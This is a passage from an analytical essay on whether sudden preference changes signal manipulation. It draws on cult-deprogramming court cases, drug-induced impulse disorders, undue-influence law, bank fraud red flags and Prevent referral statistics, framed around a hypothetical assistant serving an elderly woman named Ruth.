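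Kirkpatrick seems to have had the stronger statistical argument, but the sample limits what any analysis can show. James Lewis and David Bromley, who study new religions, pointed out that it included many people who had been deprogrammed and some who were in therapy when they answered. Their distress might have come from the group, from the way they left it, or from what their therapists had taught them to look for. Other surveys of the period had the same bias. Of 49 former members in two surveys from 1979 and 1982, 31 had left through forced deprogramming or a court order, and only six had left voluntarily.

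A more basic problem is that the argument was about harm, and nobody in it compared how suddenly members had changed with how suddenly other people change. A likelihood ratio requires that comparison. Even if every group in the survey damaged its members, that would not show that sudden change is a good way to identify people who have been damaged.

### How many people joined

Most people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops did not join, which is evidence against the claim that recruiters could overpower people's judgement in a weekend. The Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, alarmed parents more than almost any other group. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended its workshops in the London area. About 90% had no further involvement, and under 4% were members two years later.

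American reports suggest a similar pattern. Robbins, in *Religious Movements, the State, and the Law*, cites a journalist's estimate that eight out of ten people who came to one of the Church's free dinners left without further contact. Robbins also cites a psychiatric study by Galanter and colleagues (1979), in which 97% of members said that others had at most shown disapproval or argued a little to keep them from leaving. Those members had stayed, so they may not be the best witnesses to the pressure. The same study found that people often did not know at first that a church was running the workshops they attended.

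Langone replied to Barker that 4% is remarkably high. The Church expected unusual commitment, and few organisations could invite a thousand strangers for a few days and still have nearly forty of them as members two years later. Barker and Langone can both be right, because 4% is far too low for a technique that overrides the will but high for an ordinary invitation to change one's life. The low rate also doesn't show that those who joined did so freely, since a swindler who telephones a thousand pensioners and deceives forty of them has the same success rate.

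Anthony, in *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy*, reports J. Stillson Judah's figure that 75% of the Unification Church's new converts left voluntarily within a year. An assistant to one of these people would have seen two abrupt changes in that time, one into the group and one out of it, with no deprogrammer involved.

### Deprogramming

Deprogrammers claimed to restore the person a group had taken over. The Syracuse Herald-Journal (1980) reported that Rabbi Maurice Davis had deprogrammed about 150 young people, most of whom resisted at first and eventually admitted that the group had duped them. A person who gives in after days of argument in a locked room might say they had been duped whether or not it was true, but parents took such reversals as proof that the old self had been there all along.

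Langone, who was sympathetic to the families, surveyed parents and found that 37% of forced deprogrammings ended with the member returning to the group, at least for a time. Deprogramming therefore seems to have produced a rapid change far more often (63%) than the workshops did (4% in Barker's study). The comparison is rough, because the parents who answered may have been the more satisfied ones, and their children already had homes and friends to go back to. Still, anyone who believed that a swift change under pressure indicates mind control had at least as much reason to suspect the deprogrammers as the workshops.

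Defenders of deprogramming could answer that it gave people facts the group had hidden. Learning a hidden fact is a good reason to change one's mind, but this doesn't explain why deprogrammers had to confine people to present those facts. By the mid-1980s, some counsellors had begun to offer the same information to members who agreed to talk, and many in the field came to believe that this worked at least as well.

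### *Katz v. Superior Court*

Parents could face kidnapping charges for forcible deprogramming, so some asked for a court's permission first. They sought *conservatorship*, in which a judge puts one adult in charge of another who can't manage alone. In March 1977, a San Francisco judge heard such requests from the parents of five Unification Church members, all over 21. *Katz v. Superior Court* (Sims, 1977), the opinion of the appeal court that reviewed the case, gives the evidence in detail.

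Each set of parents filed an identical declaration, which gave 1976 as the year their child's involvement began and listed the changes that had followed. The first was "Abrupt personality changes", the second was that the child's money had gone to the group's leaders, and the third was that the child appeared to be a victim of mind control. Yet one of the five, Barbara Underwood, had been a member for four years by the time her father testified. He said she had once been curious about politics and critical of things she disliked, but had become childlike, relentlessly cheerful and interested in almost nothing outside the movement. He may well have been right about all of it, but the declaration called the changes abrupt, and he was describing changes over four years.

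The parents' psychiatrist and a psychologist jointly interviewed each of the five members for about an hour and a quarter. The psychiatrist reported fixed smiles, wide eyes, patchy memories of childhood and a narrow range of answers, and said they did not respond as one would expect from people of their background and personality. Since he hadn't known them earlier, his baseline was partly an average young American and partly whatever the parents had told him. Ruth's assistant would have a much better baseline because it could draw on three years of her own choices.

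Under questioning, the psychiatrist agreed that Underwood was not psychotic and had no standard diagnosis. The psychologist, who had studied prisoners of war from Korea, said that the members' drawings resembled those of prisoners who had undergone coercive persuasion, the technical name for brainwashing. A second psychiatrist and a second psychologist, testifying for the members, found no such symptoms and argued that the experiences in question usually accompany religious devotion. One member, Leslie Brown, had left the group, thought about it for four days and gone back.

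After more than two weeks of hearings, the judge granted all five requests without making findings of fact. He cited the love of a parent for a child as his reason and said he did not have to go beyond that.

The members appealed at once, and the appeal court sided with them for three main reasons. First, the law let a judge appoint a conservator for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". The court thought this standard workable for the loss of property, which can be measured, but too vague for beliefs. Advertisers and salesmen are artful too, and there is no agreed religious truth against which to judge whether someone has been deceived. Second, the members could feed, clothe and house themselves. If they needed psychiatric treatment, the parents had to use the mental health laws, with their safeguards. Anything less, Sims wrote, would "license kidnaping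 for the purpose of thought control". Third, a court that asks whether faith or coercion changed someone's way of life is already questioning whether the faith is valid, and the Constitution forbids that.

The court accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the parents' experts, and it did not decide that brainwashing was a myth. It never doubted that the five had changed. The parents had detected a real change, as the detector did in the wireless market when Intel announced its chip, and only its cause remained in dispute. This is probably the most useful feature of the case for judging sudden preference shifts as a warning sign.

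By the time the court ruled, three of the five had stopped contesting their conservatorships. The judge had signed the orders on 25 March. Within about ten days, Underwood had dismissed her lawyers and consented to the conservatorship, and the lawyers told the court that they could not find out whether she had done so freely. Brown and Jacqueline Katz had signed similar papers by 11 April. The court therefore dismissed all three petitions, and it set aside the orders for the other two people.

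Underwood's second change was much faster than her first. After four years in the Church and two weeks in court defending it, she reversed her position in days, while she was in her parents' custody and deprogrammers were allegedly at work in breach of the appeal court's orders. The change seems to have lasted, because she later wrote a book with her mother about getting out. Perhaps she finally heard facts that the Church had kept from her. But someone who knew only the dates would have found her return to her family more suspicious than her first change.

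### New York's guardianship bills

Demand for new laws grew after November 1978, when members of the People's Temple shot dead a visiting congressman and three of his party, and 909 members then died at Jonestown in Guyana. Moore (1980), in *Piercing the Religious Veil of the So-Called Cults*, lists bills in four states on matters such as mind control and fund-raising. Moore also quotes a commentator who pointed out that what people saw in these groups was an old phenomenon, "sometimes labeled conversion".

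New York came closest to passing such a law. In 1980 its legislature approved a bill that would have let relatives obtain temporary control of a group member, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it on constitutional grounds. The legislature passed a second bill the next year, and Carey vetoed that too. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *A new move to give cult converts time to "think it over"*, the second bill would have required a family to prove that a "systematic course of coercive persuasion" had impaired the person's ability to understand or control their conduct, and that the group responsible had lied about its true goals and activities. A court could then have appointed a guardian for 45 days, during which a psychiatrist or psychologist would have run a programme to restore the person's independent judgement.

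The requirement to prove deception improved on a list of symptoms because it concerned the process behind the change. But the New York Civil Liberties Union complained that the bill did not define "psychological deterioration", which the court had to confirm, and that almost any relative could apply. Ruth's case shows why the second complaint matters. Her grandson stopped getting help with his rent in the same week that she offered her savings to a stranger. He might sincerely fear for her, but he would also gain from a finding that she was not herself.

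The proposed response was also severe, given that the sign's reliability was unknown. Holding a transfer for a few days does an innocent convert little harm, but forty-five days under a guardian, with a professional working on her judgement, would be a serious wrong if she had merely found a religion. The idea nonetheless outlasted the bills. As recently as 2017, a proposal for court-ordered interventions included testimony about a drastic change in behaviour in the evidence that a family could bring.

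### Delgado's case for intervention

Richard Delgado, a law professor, made the most careful argument for state intervention. He began from informed consent, the standard doctors must meet before they operate. A person consents only if she knows what she is agreeing to and is able to weigh it. In *When Religious Exercise Is Not Free*, Delgado (1984) argues that many recruits never have that knowledge and that ability at the same time. In his account, a recruit can think clearly at the first dinner, but her hosts hide who they are and what membership involves. She learns more as the weeks pass, but fatigue, guilt and group pressure wear down her judgment, so that by the time she knows everything she can no longer refuse.

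Spear (1980) reports Delgado's argument that the Constitution protects religious belief absolutely but has never protected all religious conduct, so courts may weigh a group's practices against the harm they do. In *Religious Totalism as Slavery*, Delgado (1980) argued instead from the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. He compared the groups with those in earlier cases of slavery and forced labour, found the results inconclusive, and turned to the values behind the amendment. This second argument concerns the condition in which members live, which is a form of capture if he was right, regardless of how quickly they entered it.

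Speed also matters little in Delgado's argument from consent. He describes a gradual process in which the group releases information only as fast as the recruit's resistance falls. Margaret Singer, a psychologist and one of the best-known supporters of the brainwashing theory, similarly argues in *The process of brainwashing* that the key is to keep people unaware that anyone is moving them along a path of change. People can easily notice a sudden break in their own values, so a competent manipulator would avoid causing one. The theorists who did most to explain how groups might corrupt their members thus gave a reason to expect that the worst cases would not look abrupt, at least to the members themselves.

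The parents could reply that, as outsiders, they might not have seen weeks of slow pressure until the day a student left college and moved into a commune. That is quite possible, and earlier examples have shown how a gradual change can produce a sudden choice. But James's converts also changed slowly and out of sight before they changed in public, so a sudden choice does little to distinguish them from the students.

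### Anthony's answer

Dick Anthony, a psychologist who studied the new religions, objected first to Delgado's evidence. Much of it came from journalists, unsworn testimony and clinicians who dealt with worried parents, and almost none came from research in social science journals. One of the doctors Delgado cited had a son in the Hare Krishna movement.

Anthony mainly argued that converts had reasons of their own. In his account, most people who joined the strictest groups were already looking for something like them, and had tried looser groups and left. They found ordinary society morally confusing and wanted clear rules and firm authority. A conversion that amazed the parents was therefore the end of a search they had not known about. Attending other groups is better evidence of such a search than a stray prayer and a dream, because it leaves a record that an assistant keeping the convert's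 calendar might have seen.

But a motive for joining does not rule out manipulation. Swindlers look for lonely people because the lonely want company, and Anthony accepted that some of these groups recruited by deception and controlled what members could find out. He thought the authoritarian groups were few and small. In his view, some of them did harm but also helped some members, and many milder groups occasionally hurt someone. In a debate among lawyers and psychologists, *Regulation of Alternative Religions by Law or Private Action* (Redlich, 1980), he concluded that no court could know in advance that a given group would harm a given person. He favoured research and voluntary counselling.

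A 1977 survey that Anthony cites gives some idea of the base-rate problem. In it, 34% of Americans said they had been born again. If only one in fifty of them had changed abruptly, that would still be roughly a million adults, almost certainly far more than all the authoritarian communes in the country could have held. So even if a detector based on sudden change caught every commune recruit, most of the people it flagged would have been people who had started going to a different church.

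The lawyer Patrick Wall, speaking in the same debate, rejected this kind of caution. He said that if a group got hold of his son, he would send two men to fetch him the next day. The law has long excused a person who breaks a rule to prevent something worse, such as someone who runs across the road against the lights to save a child from a truck. Wall thought that parents who retrieved their children this way were in the same position, and said that no jury had yet convicted them. Jeremiah Gutman, a civil liberties lawyer, answered that a child whose ambitions have changed is not a child in front of a truck. Wall was worried about missing real cases and Gutman about false alarms, but neither estimated how common these errors were.

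Robbins thought the word "brainwashing" had made the problem harder. It covers both things a court can investigate, such as lies and locked doors, and a claim about lost free will that no one knows how to test. In *Constructing cultist mind control*, Robbins also quotes the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz's remark that people use the word only for influences they disapprove of. Scholars had developed the idea to explain what happened in prison camps, where guards controlled everything a prisoner did, but most of the new religions had no such power over their members.

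One of Wall's own stories supports taking the parts separately. A man in California who had lost the use of his arms and legs in a road accident received a $1.25 million settlement. The brother of a religious leader told him that he would be able to move again within a year if he gave the group its share. He signed a cheque for about $250,000 with a pencil between his teeth. A year later he was still in his wheelchair, so he sued and got the money back. His case depended on a false promise that had plainly failed by a set date, and it would have been just as strong if he had taken ten years to decide.

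## Sudden change as a warning sign in medicine, wills, banking and counter-extremism

Neurologists, probate judges, bank staff and teachers already treat a sudden change in what a person wants or does as a reason to look closer. Each profession has its own way of finding out why the change happened.

### A medicine that creates new wants

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward. Doctors often treat it with *dopamine agonists*, drugs that imitate dopamine. These help patients move, but they also lead some to gamble, shop, binge on food or pursue sex more than they ever did before. Doctors call these problems *impulse-control disorders*.

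In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a study of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. Of those taking an agonist, 17.1% had at least one of these four disorders, compared with 6.9% of the rest. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found similar rates in Luxembourg, where 15.4% of 253 patients on an agonist and 6.9% of 217 others were affected.

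Other estimates depend heavily on the place and on what counts as a disorder. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai*, found nine cases among 217 patients, or about 4%. A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, found a rate of about 45%, but it included milder behaviour, such as excessive devotion to a hobby. The link with the drug is more consistent. In the Spanish study *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, the risk rose with the dose.

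If a patient on an agonist takes up gambling, his doctor has good reason to suspect the drug but can't be sure. In Luxembourg, 39 of the patients on an agonist had a disorder. At the rate among the other patients, about 17 of them would have had one anyway, so the drug would account for slightly more than half the cases. This assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike, which they may not have been. The date of a patient's first bet doesn't show whether the drug caused his gambling.

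The doctor can find out by reducing the dose and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Corvol and colleagues, who followed about 400 French patients for several years, reported in 2018 that the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. In the European survey, most of the behaviours were also less common among people who had stopped taking the drug than among those still on it. Stopping can bring back stiffness and cause anxiety or depression, so doctors do it slowly.

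Abruptness matters little here. In Luxembourg, the disorders became more common over two years among patients on agonists, and in the French study about half of those who had ever taken one developed a disorder within five years. A patient may take the same pills for a long time before he changes, and the change may be too gradual for him to notice. An assistant that knew about the prescription would learn more from it than from how his spending changed over time.

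Most people would probably count this as value corruption, even though nobody manipulated these patients. It is hard to believe that an assistant should help a man gamble away his house because of a side effect. The Spanish study slightly complicates that judgement, because patients with these disorders more often had a history of similar problems. In some of them, the drug may have strengthened a desire they already had.

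### A tumour that grew back

*From Neuroscience to Law* retells a more extreme change, which the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described in 2003. A 40-year-old man with no known sexual interest in children began collecting pornography, some of it involving children, and made advances to his young stepdaughter, for which he was convicted. He later went to hospital with a headache. There he propositioned the nurses, had trouble with his balance, and seemed not to care that he had wet himself. A scan showed a tumour pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes that helps control impulses.

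After surgeons removed the tumour, the behaviour stopped. The man completed a programme for sexual compulsion and went home. About a year later his headaches returned and he began secretly collecting pornography again. A scan showed that the tumour had grown back, and treating it ended the symptoms again.

A single operation would have proved less, because the programme might have cured him. But the programme can't explain why the behaviour came back along with the tumour. Each further match between the behaviour and the tumour makes coincidence less likely, regardless of how quickly the man changed. The doctors looked for a tumour because he had a headache and poor balance. If they had scanned everybody with a new and disturbing sexual interest, they would have found very few tumours. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, found only 64 cases of this kind in the medical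 literature.

It is less clear what the tumour changed. Joyal thinks that most such patients have become generally impulsive rather than acquired a new sexual interest. *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia* raises the possibility that in this case the loss of control exposed an interest the man already had. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here, since the same behaviour could come from a change in what he wanted or in how he acted on what he wanted. Removing the tumour identified the cause of the behaviour but not which of these had changed. An assistant wouldn't need to know, because in either case the new behaviour was a poor guide to how it should serve him.

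For Ruth, the equivalent test would be to stop the telephone calls for a month and see whether she still wanted to send the money. If her old wishes returned, that would be fairly strong evidence against the caller, but it would prove much less if they didn't. A drug stops acting once it leaves the body, but someone who has come to believe that her grandson is a thief may go on believing it for years after the last call, just as she would go on believing something true that the caller had told her. The test would also mean cutting Ruth off from a person she wanted to talk to, which her assistant has no right to do because of an alarm alone.

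### Late changes to a will

A judge in a dispute over a will can't run this test either, because the person whose wishes are in doubt is dead. Typically, an old man's children complain that he had always meant to leave them his house but left it to a new friend or a carer a few months before he died. They claim *undue influence*, which means, roughly, that someone else's wishes replaced his.

California has one of the fullest legal definitions. It describes undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity, and tells courts to consider four things:

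1. How vulnerable the person was, for instance through illness, isolation or dependence.
2. What authority the other party had over them, as a carer, relative, lawyer or spiritual adviser might.
3. What that party did, including controlling the person's medicine, contacts or sleep, and using "haste or secrecy" to make changes.
4. How fair the result was, including how far it departed from what the person had previously intended.

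An abrupt change to a will could count under the last two headings, but under the statute an inequitable result is not enough by itself to prove undue influence. A shift detector measures only how far the new will departs from earlier intentions, and perhaps the haste of the change. To prove their case, the children would need evidence about their father's condition and what the friend did.

The law in England and Wales makes a challenge harder still. The leading modern summary is Mr Justice Lewison's judgment in *Edwards v Edwards* (2007). The challenger must prove coercion, meaning pressure that overpowers the person's wishes without convincing their judgement. Facts that are consistent with undue influence aren't enough if they are also consistent with something else. A sudden change nearly always has another possible explanation, so it could hardly ever decide a case. Lewison also noted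 that a "drip drip" approach can be very effective at wearing down someone who is weak or ill, which is another reason not to read much into the absence of a sudden change.

*Edwards* also covers something very close to what Ruth's caller may have done. A court can set a will aside for *fraudulent calumny* if someone dishonestly turned the person making it against a relative who would otherwise have inherited. The accuser must have known the accusation was false or not cared whether it was true. In *Edwards*, a mother left everything to one son, who had poisoned her mind against another, and the court set the will aside. She may have been clear-headed and reasoned sensibly from what she believed. Because the defect was the lie, the thing to investigate was whether the other son had done what his brother said. Ruth's assistant could do something similar if it can check whether any money is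 missing.

In England, lifetime gifts like the one Ruth proposes are easier to challenge than wills. If she trusted the caller in money matters and the gift was too large for ordinary motives to explain, the court would presume undue influence, and he would have to prove that she had acted freely. English courts have not applied this presumption to wills, partly because people normally leave their property to those they trust most. In May 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended allowing courts to infer undue influence over a will when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it.

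### Who benefits

Under all these rules, it matters who gains from the change, which no shift detector checks. In *Barry v Butlin* (1838), an English court held that courts should be suspicious when someone who prepares a will also benefits from it. California presumes fraud or undue influence when a dependent adult leaves property to a paid carer in a will made while the carer was looking after them, or within 90 days before or after that period. The presumption doesn't apply if an independent lawyer has advised the person without the carer present and certified that the gift was free of undue influence. The lawyer can therefore question the person while they are still alive.

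A second sign of this kind can make alarms much more reliable. In the invented example at the start, about 11% of alarms were right. Suppose that a newcomer who has been in frequent contact with the person stands to gain in 80% of the correct alarms but only 10% of the false ones. If the assistant considered only alarms with such a newcomer, about 97 would remain, and 48 of them, or about half, would be right. These percentages are also invented, and the real ones would depend on how strict the definition of a newcomer who gains is. Almost every large gift benefits someone, and a sincere convert's new church would often fit the description.

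The sign is also absent when the corruption wasn't caused by someone who profits from it. No one gained from the tumour, and a casino may gain from a Parkinson's patient's gambling but didn't cause it. The sign is absent too when a husband wears down his wife's independence over four years, because he is not a newcomer.

It can also make an innocent person look guilty. Robert Kaufmann, a wealthy New Yorker, lived with another man, Walter Weiss, for about ten years until Kaufmann's death in 1959. In a series of wills he left Weiss more and more of his estate, and he wrote his family a letter explaining how much Weiss had done for him. His relatives claimed undue influence. A jury agreed, and New York's appeal courts upheld the verdict in 1964 and 1965. The 1964 court treated the letter's warmth as evidence that Weiss had controlled him.

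Legal scholars such as Ray Madoff have since used the case to argue that the doctrine often protects conventional families at the expense of what the dead person wanted. That seems right about Kaufmann, since his wishes had changed in steps over years and he had given his reasons. If he had left the same money to a wife, few people would have asked whether she had changed his mind, so asking who benefits is a reliable test only if the person asking has a sound view of who should benefit.

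### Banks

A bank can notice a sudden change in time to stop a payment. In June 2022 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, issued an advisory listing behavioural and financial red flags for the financial exploitation of older people. Several of the financial red flags describe a change in the customer's behaviour, such as sudden or unusually large withdrawals, constant withdrawals from a previously dormant account, or closing savings accounts without regard to the penalties. The behavioural red flags describe the customer's situation. She may seem frightened or submissive, take instructions over a mobile phone during the transaction, or have a new carer who shows too much interest in her money.

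FinCEN warns that no single red flag is decisive and tells banks to consider the customer's history and whether several flags appear together. The behavioural flags are more informative for judging whether someone's values have been corrupted, because they concern how the customer came to her decision. If she is taking orders over the phone at the counter, that suggests she hasn't simply changed her mind. An assistant that handles only payments may never see such behaviour, although one that also handles calls might.

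Someone other than the customer sometimes causes a sudden change in an account. In a 2024 analysis, FinCEN counted 155,415 reports linked to exploitation of older people over one year, involving about $27 billion. Most of the reports about scams mentioned a stranger taking over the account. An alarm on such an account would be justified, but the customer's preferences wouldn't have changed. An assistant would need to confirm that Ruth's instructions came from her before asking whether they reflected her values.

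The same analysis found that when the thief was someone the victim knew, it was most often an adult child. Asking a relative is therefore an imperfect check. If Ruth's grandson were robbing her, an assistant that called him for reassurance would be helping him.

Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how often alerts about older customers are correct. The nearest figures cover financial crime in general. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, reported that 19 institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, so about 4% of alerts led to a report. At the typical bank that kept track, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports.

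These figures suggest that most alerts are false, as expected from the base-rate arithmetic, but they don't measure how many. Banks file reports on suspicion and usually don't learn whether they were right, and the police don't have time to pursue every real crime. The institute also had an interest in showing that the rules create a lot of useless work. Many of the alerts came from crude rules about amounts of money, and a detector closely fitted to one person's habits might do better.

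Banks respond to a weak warning sign with a short delay. American brokerage firms may hold a payment from a customer aged 65 or over for up to 15 business days if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the customer, and for longer if a review supports the suspicion. They must also try to get the name of a trusted person to contact. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for up to four working days, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. A bank would therefore need some evidence of fraud by someone else before it could delay a payment from a woman who had simply taken up a new cause.

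A delay gives the bank time to ask questions, but fraudsters prepare their victims for this. They commonly tell a customer to say that the money is for building work, or claim that the bank's staff are involved in a crime. So Ruth's calm confirmation of each instruction is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The bank would learn more by finding details that she could not give, such as the group's registered address or what it has done with other people's money.

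### What Prevent tells people to look for

Prevent, Britain's programme to stop people from becoming terrorists, asks the public to watch for changes in others. Schools, councils, hospitals and prisons have a legal duty to take part. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), anyone worried about a person can refer them to the police, and specialist officers assess the case. The officers may pass it to a local panel called *Channel*, which can offer mentoring or other help that the person is free to refuse.

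For several years, official advice on radicalisation named sudden change as a warning sign. The 2023 version of *Managing risk of radicalisation in your education setting*, written for schools and colleges in England, listed "a sudden change in behaviour" among signs that a pupil might be at risk. It ranked this sign at the same level as an attraction to conspiracy theories or withdrawal from family and friends. Staff were to explore such signs by asking what had triggered the behaviour, whether it formed a pattern and what else was happening in the pupil's life. The guidance classed a new interest in a religion or political ideology as a low-risk sign that did not necessarily need exploring.

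The Department for Education replaced this advice in September 2026. According to Safeguarding Network's *Prevent Update 2026* (2026), staff should now consider whether there is evidence of extremist narratives, support for terrorism or curiosity about it, vulnerabilities, and worrying contacts or activity online. None of these depends on how quickly a person changes. The Home Office's general advice, *Get help for radicalisation concerns*, lists signs such as downloading propaganda and dressing to match an extremist group, and doesn't mention speed either. It tells professionals to find out why a change is happening before they draw conclusions.

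Local advice is less consistent. A handout for schools on the website of Enfield Council, in London, includes "Converting to a new religion" among its signs, which the lawyers who fought the guardianship bills of the 1980s would have objected to. Harrow Council's *Preventing Radicalisation* defines radicalisation as a slow process but lists sudden changes among the signs. These are compatible if slow changes in belief produce sudden changes in conduct, as with the man who left the chess club for the choir. Torbay Council's *ACT Early* more usefully describes the sign as a change with no obvious explanation. This would exclude a pupil who changed abruptly because her father had just died, whereas a test based only on speed would include her.

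Even a good description of the warning signs fits a great many teenagers. ACT Early's *Signs of radicalisation in a teen*, from the counter-terrorism police, says that many of the signs are typical teenage behaviour and tells parents to consider how intense the behaviour is.

### Why Prevent's figures don't give a false-alarm rate

In the year to September 2025, people made a record 10,293 referrals to Prevent in England and Wales, 39% more than in the previous year. ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025* reports that Channel panels discussed 2,159 cases and adopted 1,810, or 18% of all referrals. The other 82% were not necessarily false alarms. Amnesty International UK came close to treating unadopted referrals that way when it criticised Prevent over the previous set of figures, pointing out that 80% of referrals had not been judged to need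 Channel's help.

A false-alarm rate, however, is the share of all unaffected people whom a sign flags. England and Wales have about 62 million people, so even if every referral that Channel did not adopt was mistaken, the rate would be about one person in 7,000 a year. The 82% could at most be the share of alarms that were wrong, the same measure calculated for Ruth's assistant in the invented example.

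It isn't a good measure of that either. The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025), which covers the year to March 2025, explains that cases closed without further action include people who were already receiving support or were too dangerous for Prevent to handle. Some cases were adopted only because the panel wanted to find out whether the person was at risk.

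The share of referrals adopted as cases can also change when the referrals themselves haven't. It rose from 7% to 17% in the year to March 2025, mainly because officials started counting a case when the panel decided to adopt it instead of when the person consented. The 767 people recorded as consenting made up about 9% of that year's 8,778 referrals, the same as the average under the old method. Public attention also affects the number of referrals. *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme* (Rennolds, 2026) cites a review by Lord Anderson, formerly the programme's independent commissioner, which attributed a surge in early 2025 to publicity about the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024.

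That case also shows that a panel or a police officer can misjudge a referral. The killer had been referred to Prevent three times. According to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*, officials closed the case each time because they found no clear evidence of an extremist ideology. Those referrals would look like false alarms in the statistics. Anderson (2025) also examined the case of Ali Harbi Ali, whose school referred him in 2014, seven years before he murdered the MP Sir David Amess.

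Mistakes in the other direction are even harder to find, because a boy whom a mentor talks out of joining a violent group looks from then on like a boy who was never going to join one. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found evidence that Channel helps the people it supports, but called it inherently difficult to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism. It also found that panels were discussing more borderline cases, which raises the risk that two areas would decide the same case differently.

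The figures do show which concerns panels take seriously. The table covers the year to March 2025.

| Type of concern | Referrals | Adopted by Channel | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme right-wing | 1,798 | 612 | 34% |
| Islamist extremism | 870 | 226 | 26% |
| No ideology, but another susceptibility | 1,908 | 198 | 10% |
| No ideology identified | 3,009 | 132 | 4% |

Panels were about eight times as likely to adopt a case with a right-wing concern as one in which nobody had identified an ideology. This is partly because their job is to look for ideology, so the table doesn't prove that ideology is the better predictor of violence, and the Southport killer is a reason to doubt that it is. The statistics also don't record whether a person had changed suddenly, so they can't show whether that phrase in the old school guidance helped teachers find pupils at risk or mainly led them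 to refer pupils with other troubles.

Many of those referred did have other problems. About half of all referrals in the year to March 2025 ended with the police directing the person to another service, most often in education, health or the local council. About a third involved a recorded mental health condition or a condition such as autism. A teacher who reports a pupil's sudden withdrawal may be wrong about terrorism and still have noticed depression or abuse at home. Ruth's assistant could likewise be wrong about the caller and still have noticed an illness. Ruth is 71, and reversing years of habits in a week might be the first sign of a stroke or dementia. A doctor would want to know about it even if the group that wants her savings is what it claims to be.

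## Controlled experiments on gradual and rapid influence

When a teacher refers a withdrawn pupil or a bank holds up a widow's payment, often nobody learns for certain what caused the change. Experimenters do know, because they decide at random whom to influence. To estimate a likelihood ratio, they can compare how often sudden changes appear among people they influenced and people they left alone. However, their experiments are limited to small stakes and short periods. No ethics committee would let a psychologist turn a woman against her grandson, so the experiments use jars of coins, bribes in a computer game and opinions about petrol tax.

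### Slow and sudden routes to dishonesty

People might overlook wrongdoing if it grows slowly enough. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tested this by asking 76 people to check guesses of the amount of money in a series of jars of pennies, each holding about $10. To approve a guess, a participant had to sign a statement that she honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. She earned 4% of every guess she approved, so high guesses paid better, but a computer checked one decision in ten, and she lost $5 if she had approved a guess outside that range.

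Half the participants saw the guesses stay close to $10 for ten rounds and jump to $14 in the eleventh. The other half saw them rise by about 40 cents a round and reach $14 at the same point. Both groups then saw the same inflated guesses for six rounds. Participants who had seen the slow rise approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for those who had seen the jump. In a second experiment, with 74 people, participants who had seen the slow rise also guessed higher themselves ($11.14 on average, against $10.23), although they earned money only for accurate guesses. Human reviewers, like a detector that keeps updating its baseline, seemed more likely to accept a change when it was gradual.

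That evidence is no longer reliable. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that a direct replication of one of the studies had not confirmed the result. He had taken part in the replication and no longer stands by the paper's claims. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators record the origin of the data in their joint papers. They set it up after allegations of fabricated data in some of Gino's other papers, which Gino denies. The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data.

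The failed replication removes the main experimental reason for thinking that people notice slow change less readily than sudden change, though one failure doesn't prove that they notice both equally readily. A detector with a moving baseline will still miss a slow drift because the baseline moves with it, but a friend or relative who looks back over Ruth's year might do better.

Other experiments have studied the person doing wrong rather than the person watching. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one by David Welsh and colleagues, published in 2015. They gave 73 students three rounds of maths problems and let them mark their own work and pay themselves from an envelope of cash. One group could take $2.50 for each correct answer in every round, another could take nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 in the third, and for the rest the payment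 rose from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50. A hidden code on the papers let the researchers see who had cheated. Students whose payments rose gradually cheated at about twice the rate of the others.

The cheating may not have increased gradually, even though the stakes did. Big Think quotes researchers' figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Half the students on the rising scale cheated in the first round, for 25 cents a problem, and 60% cheated in the last. About 30% of the students with no earlier chance to cheat did so in the last round. If these figures are from the same experiment, most of the students who ended up cheating for large sums had probably started at the first opportunity, and a detector would have had no honest baseline to compare them with. The groups were also small. If they were roughly equal in size, 60% would be about fifteen students and 30% about seven.

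Lying does not always grow with practice either. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* cites work by Garrett and colleagues in which people told bigger self-serving lies over time, apparently because lying bothered them less each time. In the paper's own first experiment, dishonesty tended to decline. The paper suggests that how participants were paid may explain the difference. Garrett's participants earned money on one random trial, while the paper's participants earned money on every trial they got right.

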